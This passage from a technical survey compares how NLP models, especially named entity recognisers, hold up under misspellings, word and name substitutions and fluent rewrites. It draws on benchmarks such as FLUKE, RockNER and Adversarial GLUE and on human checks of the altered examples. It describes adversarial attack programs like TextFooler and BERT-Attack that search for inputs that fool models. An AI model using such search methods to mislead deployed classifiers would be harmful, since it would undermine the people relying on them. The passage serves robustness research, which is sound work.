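| What a reader notices | A mistake that is usually easy to read past | Often nothing, unless the new word sounds odd |
| What it imitates | Typing and scanning errors, or misspelling to evade a filter | News about other people and places, or the same point in other words |
| How the label can go wrong | The misspelling happens to be another word | The new name has another type, or the new word changes the meaning |
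| Likely remedy | Spelling correction, or training on misspelled text | Training on more varied names and wording |

Readers cope well with changed letters. People classified Ebrahimi and colleagues' news items with a median accuracy of 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered versions. Pruthi and colleagues checked 50 reviews that an attack had altered successfully and found that 48 still expressed the same sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

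The risk that a character-level change produces another real word is small but depends on the word. Gao and colleagues argue that it is negligible because there are about eight billion seven-letter strings and at most about 50,000 words in a typical dictionary. This underestimates the risk, since words are not spread evenly among possible strings. Deleting the first letter of *ships*, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did in one example, gives *hips*. In named entity recognition, swapping two letters turns *Paris* into *Pairs* and *Brian* into *Brain*, and the old label may no longer be right. Ebrahimi and colleagues avoided this in their main experiment by allowing only changes that produced strings outside the vocabulary.

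When a whole word changes, no such simple rule ensures that the original label still applies. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to words, they required each replacement to be close in meaning to the original word and to have the same part of speech. With these limits, they could create only 41 examples that fooled the target model, about 2% of the film reviews it had classified correctly. The searches in the previous section succeeded far more often, but they used different filters and targeted other models.

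### Why a spelling corrector does not help with a new name

Pruthi and colleagues defend BERT with a separate network meant to recognise each word before it reaches BERT. The network's input for a word is its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so swapping inner letters, as in *beuatiful* for *beautiful*, does not change the input. For other errors, the network uses the surrounding words to help identify the intended word.

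The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so it also needs a rule for words it cannot identify. The simplest rule is to pass them on unchanged. Another is to use a second recogniser trained on more text, and a third is to replace them with a neutral word such as *a*. The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews when the attacker could use any type of edit.

| Defence | No attack | One letter edit | Two letter edits |
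|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word for unknown words | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Replacing unknown words with a neutral word gives the best protection in reviews because it leaves an attacker with few distinct inputs to try, but it is a poor choice for text full of names. On 200 sentence pairs from a paraphrase test, it lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% even without an attack. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the loss to the recogniser changing correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words alone kept accuracy at 89.0%.

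The same would happen with *A.A. Sidhu* in OntoRock. The name contains no error, so a perfect corrector would leave it unchanged, and the example would be just as difficult for the NER model. An imperfect corrector might replace *Sidhu* with a more familiar word and remove the name that the model is supposed to find.

NER systems can also be trained on altered input. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes a system trained on small changes to its input that are chosen to increase its error. This training may make the system less sensitive to odd spellings, but it does not add knowledge of names.

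### Capital letters, random strings and transliterated names

Fluent replacements are harder to distinguish from character-level changes when there is no obvious misspelling. Changing *Battlefield 3* to *battlefield 3* alters a character but keeps the spelling. English marks names with capitals, so the change removes evidence that an NER model could reasonably use. As with a typing error, a reader can restore the original, and the change is common in casual messages. Writing text entirely in capitals has a similar effect because every word then looks like a name.

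A tokenizer breaks a random string used as a name into unfamiliar pieces, as it does with a misspelled word. But the random string has no original spelling to restore, so the strings that Yan and colleagues put into reading comprehension passages were an extreme form of entity substitution. The large performance losses they caused are not evidence about typing errors.

Names transliterated from another script often have several accepted spellings, such as *Mohammed* and *Muhammad*. These differ by only a few letters, but a spelling corrector that changes one to the other may give a person the wrong name. Replacing one with the other tests whether a model handles spelling variants. Replacing an English name with a transliterated one is a different test, and Agarwal and colleagues found that its effect varies widely by country.

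### How FLUKE makes and checks its changes

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of change on the same models. Three of their 17 tests concern spelling, capitalisation and punctuation. Others replace a word, switch a verb from active to passive, add a negation, or rewrite the text in casual English or Singlish, the creole spoken in Singapore. A "geographical" test replaces names with ones from regions such as Africa, Oceania and Eastern Europe, and ordinary nouns with local cultural terms.

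GPT-4o made the changes, following one prompt template per test. Otmakhova and colleagues discarded versions that differed from the original by more letters than expected. For the four classification tasks, crowd workers then checked the results in two stages, with four people assigned to each item:

1. They judged whether the text was fluent and contained the intended change. Most tests kept 70% to 90% of their items, but only 50% survived in the test that adds prefixes or suffixes.
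2. They did the task themselves without seeing the original label, so that the researchers could correct labels that had changed and remove items with no clear answer.

For two generation tasks, solving school math problems and following written instructions, the researchers skipped the first stage and checked the answers themselves. Each test has about 100 items per task.

The score, which they call unrobustness, compares each changed item with its original:

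U = 100 × the mean of |result on the changed item − result on the original|

For most tasks, the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For NER, it is each sentence's F1. If ten of 100 answers change from correct to wrong and eight change from wrong to correct, accuracy falls by only two points, but U is 18%. A high U therefore doesn't mean that a change made the test harder. Otmakhova and colleagues count improvements because a model that succeeds only with a particular wording is also unstable.

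### FLUKE's results for names

The NER test uses Wikipedia sentences from the Few-NERD dataset, with eight entity types. Otmakhova and colleagues trained BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on the task and prompted five larger models, including two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The table lists U for ten of the 17 tests.

| Test | Mean | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
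|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographical | 25.8 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 22.0 | 27.8 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 29.0 |
| Text length | 11.8 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 12.2 | 13.1 |
| Capitalisation | 11.5 | 11.3 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 13.6 | 0.9 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
| Swapped roles | 9.3 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 12.4 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Casual style | 8.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 12.2 | 13.1 |
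| Singlish | 8.5 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| Punctuation | 7.8 | 7.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 15.0 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Replaced word | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Spelling | 5.0 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| All 17 tests | 8.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 13.0 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 8.3 |

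The geographical test has by far the highest scores, but mostly not because the models failed on the new names. Otmakhova and colleagues report that, in most cases, names from non-English regions were easier for the models to label than the originals. They do not publish F1 before and after the change, so the size of the gain is unknown.

Some of the difference may come from the labels. The original sentences have Few-NERD's labels, while crowd workers relabelled the changed sentences, with a reported agreement of only 0.59 for this test. Relabelling can't explain everything, since 94% of the items in the role-swapping test also needed new labels, yet its mean U is only 9.3. Still, eight very different models all scored between 22 and 29, which suggests that the cause lies in the items rather than in any one model's knowledge of names.

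BERT, GPT-2 and T5 have identical scores for text length and casual style, so one set is probably a copying error. BERT's score of 0.9 for capitalisation is also odd, because the listed version distinguishes capitals from small letters. A version that converts everything to lower case should score close to zero.

DeepSeek R1 has the highest average, and Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less robust on this task. But they ran both reasoning models at a setting that makes answers vary between runs, and the other three large models at one that minimises this. They don't report the reasoning models' U on unchanged text, so part of DeepSeek R1's score, which was at least 8.2 on every test, may be ordinary variation between runs.

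### Are fluent changes harder than changed letters?

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that models are, on average, less stable under natural, fluent changes than under corrupted text. The next table gives the mean U across models for each task, and its last column gives the unweighted mean of the six tasks.

| Test | NER | Coreference | Contradiction in dialogue | Sentiment | Mathematics | Instructions | Mean |
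|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Punctuation | 7.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| Capitalisation | 11.5 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| Replaced word | 6.5 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Casual style | 8.8 | 15.8 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| Active to passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Geographical | 25.8 | 8.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
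| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 23.2 | 19.5 |

The published summary across tasks shows a wider gap, with 2.9 for spelling and 11.3 for casual style, compared with 4.0 and 8.7 here. Its rows apparently average different sets of tasks. The spelling figure matches the mean of the contradiction, sentiment and mathematics tasks alone, while the style figure leaves out contradiction and sentiment.

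The conclusion holds for spelling, which has a lower mean than any of the fluent changes in the table, but not for capitalisation, which equals word replacement on average and exceeds it for NER, mathematics and instructions. Otmakhova and colleagues name NER and instructions as exceptions.

Replacing a word is the fluent change closest to context substitution, though FLUKE's version includes some invented words. The mean score is higher with replaced words than with misspellings in all six tasks, but the difference is at most four points and does not hold for every model. For NER, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were slightly more stable with replaced words, and Llama 3.1 scored the same on both. For coreference, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 also did better with replaced words, while all five larger models did worse. With about 100 items per test, a difference of two or three points for one model could easily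 be due to chance.

Negation raises the average for fluent changes the most, but it often changes the correct answer, as it did for 53% of items in the sentiment task. A model that overlooks the word *not* will fail many of these items, which is a different weakness from failing on a synonym. Rewriting a sentence in Singlish also changes far more text than misspelling one word.

### What a direct comparison would require

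Other published results are inconclusive. Walkowiak (2025), in *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition models against adversarial attacks*, replaced one name per text with another of the same class in two Polish datasets. The F1 of two NER systems fell by 10 to 18 points, but he did not test misspellings of the same names. He also summarises SeqAttack's results, in which letter changes were the most effective attacks on NER and word replacements produced more coherent text. That ranking conflicts with FLUKE's, although only SeqAttack searched for failures.

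A fair comparison would apply both kinds of change to the same sentences. In "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", one version could misspell the name as *Ekues* and another could use a different surname. A third could misspell *official* as *offcial*, and a fourth could replace it with *envoy*. Each version changes one word, and the name still refers to a person in all four. The researcher would choose the changes without running the model, because searching for changes that make it fail would favor the kind with more possible variants.

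Two versions of a sentence can differ in how much they change the text even if each changes only one word. The misspelling *Ekues* keeps all the letters of the original name, while a new surname may keep none. A new surname may also have more tokens than the misspelling, so the researcher should match the versions by number of tokens or report results separately for each length. People who have not seen the original should label every version, including the misspelled ones. FLUKE's published retention rates do not cover its three tests of spelling, capitalisation and punctuation.

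## Human checks on labels and fluency

The drops reported so far count as model errors only if the recorded answers are still right after the change. Most of the programs check this only automatically. Human judges rejected a large share of the text altered by search programs, and much less of the text rewritten by recent language models.

### Do readers agree that the meaning is the same?

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) collected human ratings of text altered by TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two search programs that replace words with synonyms. GeneticAttack uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and varies altered sentences over many rounds. The researchers took 100 successful attacks on reviews from each combination of program and dataset, and paid crowd workers for ten answers per example.

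The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues had proposed 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a valid change.

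Individual ratings varied a lot, with only about five of the ten workers choosing the same option on average. The wording of the question also affects the ratings. Some earlier studies asked how similar two texts were, but Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning.

In a second test, workers saw single sentences from film reviews and judged whether each was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They recognised 57% of TextFooler's sentences as altered, but also mistook 19% of the originals for altered ones. An automatic grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals. One review that began "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick".

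### Attack success under stricter filters

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's filters until people agreed, on average, that the meaning was the same. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.9, set the minimum similarity between the full original and altered texts at 0.98, and added the grammar checker. The table gives the meaning ratings and the share of attacks that succeeded against BERT.

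| Dataset | Meaning, original filters | Meaning, stricter filters | Success, original filters | Success, stricter filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word-similarity rule accounts for most of the fall. Without it, success rates rose again to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar checker raised them by less than two points.

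The share of attacks that expose a real mistake is probably higher than one in ten, because a strict threshold also discards good replacements and leaves the program fewer to try. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly selected attempts on film-review sentences. The original filters allowed nine to succeed, and the stricter ones blocked eight of those nine. One blocked attack changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which removes the criticism. Another changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which is still faint praise, yet BERT changed its answer from negative to positive. The share of film-review sentences on which a true synonym can mislead BERT therefore probably lies between 10.6% and 86.6%.

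*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports the same weakness in synonym lists. Four widely used methods produced many replacements that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning, partly because the methods ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses.

### Five annotators for each example

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used human judgements to decide which examples to keep. They ran attack programs on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. The tasks were sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP), and three kinds of inference between texts (MNLI, RTE and QNLI).

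For each task, 100 crowd workers took a training test, and between 33 and 70 qualified by getting at least 85% right. Five of those who qualified then did the task on each altered example. Wang and colleagues kept the example only if at least four of the five answers matched the original label.

They state in their summary that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The detailed figures do not support that, because automatic filters had removed most of the examples before anyone read them. One filter discarded examples that failed to fool all three of the models used to build the test, which is unrelated to whether an example is valid. Another discarded examples with more than 15% of the words changed. The table separates these steps for the five programs that change individual words. The last column can be calculated from the others.

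| Task | Removed automatically | Rejected by people | Kept | Rejected, as a share of those people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| MNLI | 80.8% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE | 77.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI | 82.1% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| QQP | 84.7% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

People therefore rejected between a half and three quarters of the examples they judged. Some of these rejections would have happened with unaltered text. On original MNLI examples, a qualified worker gave the recorded answer 80.4% of the time. If five such workers make independent errors, at least four are right on about 75% of examples, so the rule would reject about a quarter of the unaltered dataset. For SST-2, where workers were right 89.2% of the time, it would reject about 9%.

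The rejection rate also varied with the type of change. By the same calculation, depending on the task, people rejected 22% to 54% of the examples from TextBugger, which misspells words, and 52% to 83% of those from BERT-Attack, which replaces words using a masked language model. This supports the view that misspelling a word is less likely to change the correct answer than replacing it.

Models still did badly on the examples that remained. DeBERTa had the highest average of the ten systems tested, 60.9, compared with 92.7 on ordinary GLUE. The 60.9 average includes scores on sentences written by people and sentences with distracting additions, which did not go through the same check. On the BERT-Attack examples alone, which were checked, scores ranged from 43% to 73%.

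Even after human checking, the automatically attacked examples remain a selected set, because each one had fooled three models based on BERT or RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could top the ranking just by making different mistakes from those three, but reply that ELECTRA, which played no part in the selection, scored lower (41.7) than RoBERTa (50.2). That is good evidence that other models share these weaknesses, but it does not show how often such sentences occur in ordinary text.

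*Double Perturbation* (2021) searched for altered reviews in which a synonym swap would change a model's answer. Annotators judged the sentiment before and after the swap, both in the original reviews and in the ones the search found. Their judgement changed for 15% of the original reviews and 29% of the ones found, so the search roughly doubled the share of examples with a doubtful label.

### Text changed by language models

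Since 2025, benchmark builders have often used large language models to make the changes, and people have usually checked a sample. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) had five computer science students compare 800 multiple-choice questions, 200 from each of four datasets, with versions that GPT-4o-mini had altered. Depending on the dataset, they judged that the meaning was the same for 87.0% to 94.0% of the questions and the answer for 91.0% to 99.0%. These results are much better than those for synonym searches. However, the students saw both versions, which may have made them more inclined to agree, a problem that FLUKE avoided with blind relabelling.

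*Brittlebench* (2026) had three expert annotators check 35 items for each combination of six benchmarks and four types of change, 840 in all. The vast majority kept the information needed to answer the question. A language model also judged 2,400 items, and its raw agreement with the experts was 0.940. High raw agreement is easy to reach when nearly all items are valid. If 94% are valid, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 94% of the time. A check should therefore include some deliberately faulty items, and *Brittlebench* mixed in plausible-sounding paraphrases that had lost part of the meaning.

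What a human check measures also depends on when it takes place. In *RefusalBench* (2025), one expert reviewed 180 altered items per benchmark after an automatic verifier had passed them. That review estimates how many faults remain in the finished benchmark, whereas Morris and colleagues measured how many faults the attack programs produced.

*FaithformBench* (2026) also measured how faulty items affected its scores. Its changes had the opposite aim, to make valid steps of mathematical reasoning invalid. Three language models flagged 2.2% of the 12,784 changes as failing to do this. Four people checked 219 items, and in seven of their nine disagreements with the models, the models were stricter. Leaving out every flagged change moved no score by more than 0.01. The same recalculation would be useful for any changed test.

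### Checks on replaced names

Studies of entity substitution report much less human checking. Yan and colleagues renamed the answers to reading comprehension questions and checked two steps of their program by hand on 30 TriviaQA examples for each type of name.

| Step | People | Organisations | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right words to replace, with the right kind | 93.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
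| Replaced every mention in the passage | 86.7% | 96.7% | 96.7% |

With 30 examples, 86.7% means 26 were correct and four were wrong, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. An example can also fail at either of the two steps. For people's names, two examples failed at the first step and four at the second. If both checks used the same 30 examples, between four and six of them (13% to 20%) had at least one fault.

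The check covered whether the program worked as intended. Nobody tested whether a reader could still answer the question from the renamed passage. That is the greater concern for TriviaQA, because some of its passages lacked the evidence even before the names were replaced.

Lin and colleagues write that the RockNER examples in their paper "should be easily solved based on the context". That is plausible for some of them, but they did not have anyone label the altered sentences to check, so they report no human F1. They also report no human rating of the finished sentences.

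Srinivasan and Vajjala did not use human participants either. They consider the grammatical errors from masking minor and point out that the original datasets contain similar noise, such as sports scorecards and social media posts. They also suggest having people select suitable examples for the final test set.

### Kinds of fault

The published examples contain several kinds of fault, and only some of them make the recorded answer wrong.

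| Fault | Example | Is the recorded answer still right? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed meaning | TextFooler turns a "riveting" film with a "romantic ride" into a "baffling" one with a "sappy motorbike" | Probably not, since the review no longer reads as positive |
| Implausible name | A spokesman "told Watford" instead of Reuters | Yes, although nothing in the sentence indicates a football club |
| Broken grammar | "We suspect the these killings are linked to politics" | Yes |
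| Odd but valid name | "in comparison to Danish Realm" instead of China | Yes |
| Inconsistent mentions | The program renames a person in one place and misses another mention | It depends on which mention it missed |

*Watford* is a debatable case because it is also the name of a town. A reader who didn't know where the replacement came from could reasonably label it a location. *Reuters* did not have this problem because it almost always refers to a news agency.

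Broken grammar seems to harm NER least when it is away from the names. In "We suspect the these killings", the error is several words from the spokesman's name. Srinivasan and Vajjala report that a publicly available model labelled the names correctly in every version of this sentence, including the one with *Watford*.

*Danish Realm* is a real name for Denmark together with Greenland and the Faroe Islands, so it is correctly labeled as a country or state. The sentence is awkward mainly because *Danish Realm*, unlike *China*, needs *the* before it. A program that replaces only the name cannot add the article, and leaving it out removes a small clue to where the name begins.

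Inconsistent mentions matter most when the task depends on linking them. Suppose a passage introduces *Jack Higgins* and later calls him *Higgins*. If the program changes only the full name, the passage seems to be about two people and no longer supports the recorded answer to a question about *Higgins*. The NER labels would still be right, since both names refer to people. To prevent this fault, *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a test of models that grade answers based on source documents, requires that every rewritten passage support the new fact and that none still support the old one.

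### How much of a drop can come from wrong labels

Let *e* be the share of changed items with a wrong label, *a* the model's accuracy on the valid items, and *m* the share of wrong labels that its answers happen to match. Then

measured score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

Suppose a model is right on 90% of correctly labeled items, 10% of the changed items have wrong labels, and the model never matches those wrong labels. Its measured score on the changed test is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 81%. If it scored 90% on the original test, the wrong labels alone make it appear to drop nine points. The same holds for F1 in NER if the wrong labels have the right span but the wrong type.

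The formula can also be used to calculate accuracy on the valid items from the measured score. If the measured score is 72% and 10% of the labels are wrong, accuracy on the valid items is 72 / 0.9 = 80%. The wrong labels therefore account for 8 points of the apparent 18-point drop from 90%, and the other 10 points are a real drop in accuracy.

For RoBERTa-CRF on OntoRock, F1 fell from 92.4 to 63.4 when only the names changed. If we treat F1 like accuracy and suppose that 10% of the names were labeled wrong, the model would have scored about 70 on the rest, and the real drop would be 22 points instead of 29. About 31% of the labels would have to be wrong to explain the whole drop, which seems unlikely for a program that replaces cities with other cities.

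The name filter could still have raised the share of wrong labels. If a Wikidata class contained an item of the wrong kind, a model that labelled it correctly would appear to have made a mistake, and the filter would keep the name. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate names have a wrong label and a model gets 10% of the other 980 wrong. A filter that keeps only apparent mistakes retains 98 real mistakes and the 20 mislabelled names, so the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 17%. Selecting examples by failure becomes riskier as models improve. If the model got only 2% of the valid names wrong, about half of the retained names would have a wrong label.

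In Yan and colleagues' experiment, BERT's exact match on TriviaQA questions about people fell from 73.6 to 54.6. If 20% of the changed items were faulty, they could explain at most 14.7 of the 19 points lost, and only if BERT failed on all of them. The SQuAD results suggest that the real effect was smaller, because the same program lowered BERT's score on people there by only 1.1 points, from 82.8 to 81.7. Unless the program made far fewer mistakes on SQuAD, most of its faults did not prevent a correct answer. For places on TriviaQA, a 10% fault rate could explain at most 7.6 of the 36.3 points lost.

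### Is an odd but correctly labelled sentence a fair test?

Yan and colleagues defend tests with unfamiliar names because a deployed model will encounter names it has never seen. People's names vary between countries, companies choose inventive names, and new ones appear every day. They expect a robust model to find the same answer when only the name in a passage changes, and Lin and colleagues expect the same in NER. On this view, a test with only familiar names would miss the weakness that researchers want to find.

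The objection to these replacements is that a benchmark score is supposed to predict performance on text that people write. Newspapers seldom compare urbanisation in other countries with that in the Danish Realm, and a model that has learned which names usually appear in which settings is using real evidence. A test that penalises the model for this measures its performance where that evidence is useless. Readers have such expectations too, and some would take "told Watford" for a misprint.

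Morris and colleagues argue that the right standard depends on the purpose of the test. Text meant to pass unnoticed must look natural, but someone sharing an illegally copied document may not care if it looks altered, as long as it keeps its meaning. The same reasoning applies to names. *Danish Realm* is a fair test of whether a model can recognise a country that rarely appears in its training data, but a test is a good basis for estimating error rates in news only if it contains such names about as often as the news does.

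Testing people on the same sentences would settle part of this dispute. If careful annotators reached an F1 of 90 on OntoRock, the changed sentences would still contain enough information, and RoBERTa-CRF's score of 58.5 would be mostly due to the model. If they reached only 70, much of the drop would come from wrong labels, missing clues or names nobody could be expected to know.

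## Whether models rely on the name or on the context

Experiments suggest that NER models depend mainly on the name but also use the context. BERT follows the context in about three quarters of test cases where the context clearly contradicts the name's usual type. Lin and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from RockNER, a less direct test. They conclude that the models memorise the names in their training data instead of reasoning from the context. Their results don't establish this, because their program changed the names much more thoroughly than the context.

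### What the two drops in RockNER can show

Lin and colleagues reason that a model that has memorised names should cope better with a new context than with new names. RoBERTa-CRF fits this pattern, losing 29.0 F1 points when the names changed and 5.2 when the context changed.

RockNER replaced 93% of the names but only about a tenth of the words around them, so the 5.2-point loss from replacing context words clearly came from a small change. If the loss grew in proportion to the number of context words replaced, replacing all of them would lower the score by more than 40 points, though the real loss wouldn't grow so regularly. The program also selected the new names and the new wording in different ways.

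Srinivasan and Vajjala found larger drops in score from changing the context than from changing names. They didn't choose the names or the context words by their effect on a model. Across their ten combinations of dataset and model, masking up to three context words led to a lower score than using names generated by Faker in seven cases and the same score in three. This comparison is also uneven, because Faker replaced only the names of people and locations, and masking sometimes broke the grammar. Whether changing names or context lowers scores more evidently depends on how the program makes the changes.

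The small overlap between the names missed after each kind of change (a Jaccard similarity of 0.04) is not evidence of memorisation either, because a model that used both the name and the context would also make different errors depending on which one was changed. The context test provides some evidence against pure memorisation, since RoBERTa-CRF's recall fell from 91.8% to 87.0% even though the names stayed the same. Unless the new words made some labels wrong, the model had needed the original context to label at least 4.8% of the names.

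A side experiment by Yan and colleagues gives better evidence that familiar names matter. They trained an NER model on SQuAD passages, using spaCy's labels as the correct answers, and measured how often it recognised the name that answers each question. For places, accuracy was 84.4% with the original names, 83.4% with names taken from other answers in the test, and 43.2% with names from a geographical database. For people, it was 75.6%, 73.4% and 58.0%. The sentences stayed the same, and the names weren't filtered by their effect on a model. About 24% of the words in the original names were absent from names in the training passages, compared with 92% for the database names. Organisations fit this pattern less well, because most of the drop came with names already in the test, which lowered accuracy from 60.1% to 50.6%, while new names lowered it to 49.2%.

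### Hiding the name or the context

A more direct test gives a model only the name or only the context. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, ran this test on a recurrent network and on BERT. Their word-only systems label each word without the rest of the sentence. Their context-only recurrent network labels a word using its internal state just before and just after the word, but not at the word itself. For BERT, they replaced one word at a time with a placeholder that had never occurred in training.

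They trained the systems on CoNLL-2003 and tested them on its test set and on Wikipedia text. They also trained and tested the systems on separate parts of MUC-6, another English news dataset. The scores are F1 over individual words.

| System | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of training words | 67.7 | 39.8 | 65.2 |
| Word vectors only | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| Recurrent network, context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
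| Recurrent network, both | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |
| BERT, both | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |

On every dataset, models score higher with the word alone than with the context alone, and much higher with both. On MUC-6, the full BERT model scores 20 points higher than word-only BERT, which would be hard to explain if the full model had only memorised names.

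The context-only scores for BERT probably understate how well it uses context with unfamiliar names. The placeholder hides ordinary words as well as names, so the model also has to predict whether a name is there. On CoNLL-2003, about half the words it marked as part of a name were not. In OntoRock, by contrast, *A.A. Sidhu* still has capital letters and looks like a name. But the test is too easy in one respect, because hiding one word at a time leaves the rest of a longer name visible, and a reader can label the blank in "Gulf ___ Mexico" with little help from the surrounding sentence.

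Models can also use context as a shortcut. In the CoNLL-2003 test set, 32% of organisations appear in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1", and in MUC-6, 35% of people's names follow a title such as *Mr.* Learning these patterns may be of little use on other text. The context-only network's score fell by about half from CoNLL-2003 to Wikipedia, while the score from word vectors fell by less than a third. Context-only BERT did equally badly on both datasets. Training a model to rely on context therefore doesn't guarantee that it will do well on new text.

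Agarwal and colleagues also built a network that learns how much weight to give each source:

combined vector = word gate × word vector + context gate × context vector

Each gate is a number between 0 and 1. For names in CoNLL-2003, the context gate averaged 0.906 whether the network was right or wrong. The word gate averaged 0.831 when it was right and 0.651 when it was wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that the systems rely too much on the word. But if too much weight on the word caused the errors, the word gate should be high when the network is wrong. The lower value may instead mean that the network gives less weight to words it doesn't know.

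Their combination experiment is stronger evidence that models leave useful context unused. They calculated that if a perfect referee chose among full BERT, word-only BERT and context-only BERT for each word, F1 would rise from 92.5 to 96.5 on CoNLL-2003 and from 75.2 to 90.1 on Wikipedia. The full and context-only models are the same network, so BERT sometimes labels a word correctly when it is hidden and incorrectly when it is visible. No real system could gain that much, because a referee who knows the answers also benefits from lucky guesses.

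### What people can infer without the name

Lin and colleagues also assume that the context is usually enough to identify a name's type. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 200 CoNLL-2003 words that the context-only network had labelled incorrectly. Three people saw each sentence with the word hidden and chose one or more types, and the most popular choice counted as their answer.

People were right about 47 of the 200 words (23.5%). They agreed on a wrong answer for another 55.5%, and no answer had a majority for the remaining 21%. One sentence describes Alessandra Mussolini as "the granddaughter of ___'s Fascist dictator Benito Mussolini". People expected a person's name, but the missing word is *Italy*.

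These words were chosen to be hard. Of 20 words that the network had labelled correctly, people also labelled 17 correctly. Weighting the two rates by the network's 52% recall suggests that people could identify a little over half of the name words from context alone. This estimate is rough, because 20 words is a tiny sample and some of the 200 errors were on ordinary words.

When people saw the word without its sentence, they labelled 132 of the same 200 words correctly (66%). Many of their mistakes came from the dataset's conventions. *Philadelphia* usually refers to a sports team in CoNLL-2003, so it is labelled an organisation, but a reader who sees only the word will call it a location.

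If readers often can't tell a name's type from the sentence alone, it is sensible for models to depend partly on names, and a model that used context as well as people do would still lose accuracy on unfamiliar names. However, the human results aren't an upper limit for models, since context-only BERT correctly identified 49.3% of the words that people had failed to identify. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from similar contexts in the training data.

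### Names that usually have another type

The clearest test of reliance on names uses sentences where the name suggests one type of entity and the context another. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) collected such sentences from Wikipedia for *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*. Name regularity bias means relying on the type that a name suggests and disregarding the context. For example, in "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", *Obama* is a Japanese city, but the models they tested labelled it as a person.

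They built the test, called NRB, in four steps:

1. They took names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles about different things with the same name.
2. They looked up the type of each article's subject in Freebase, a public database, and assumed that the name had this type throughout the article.
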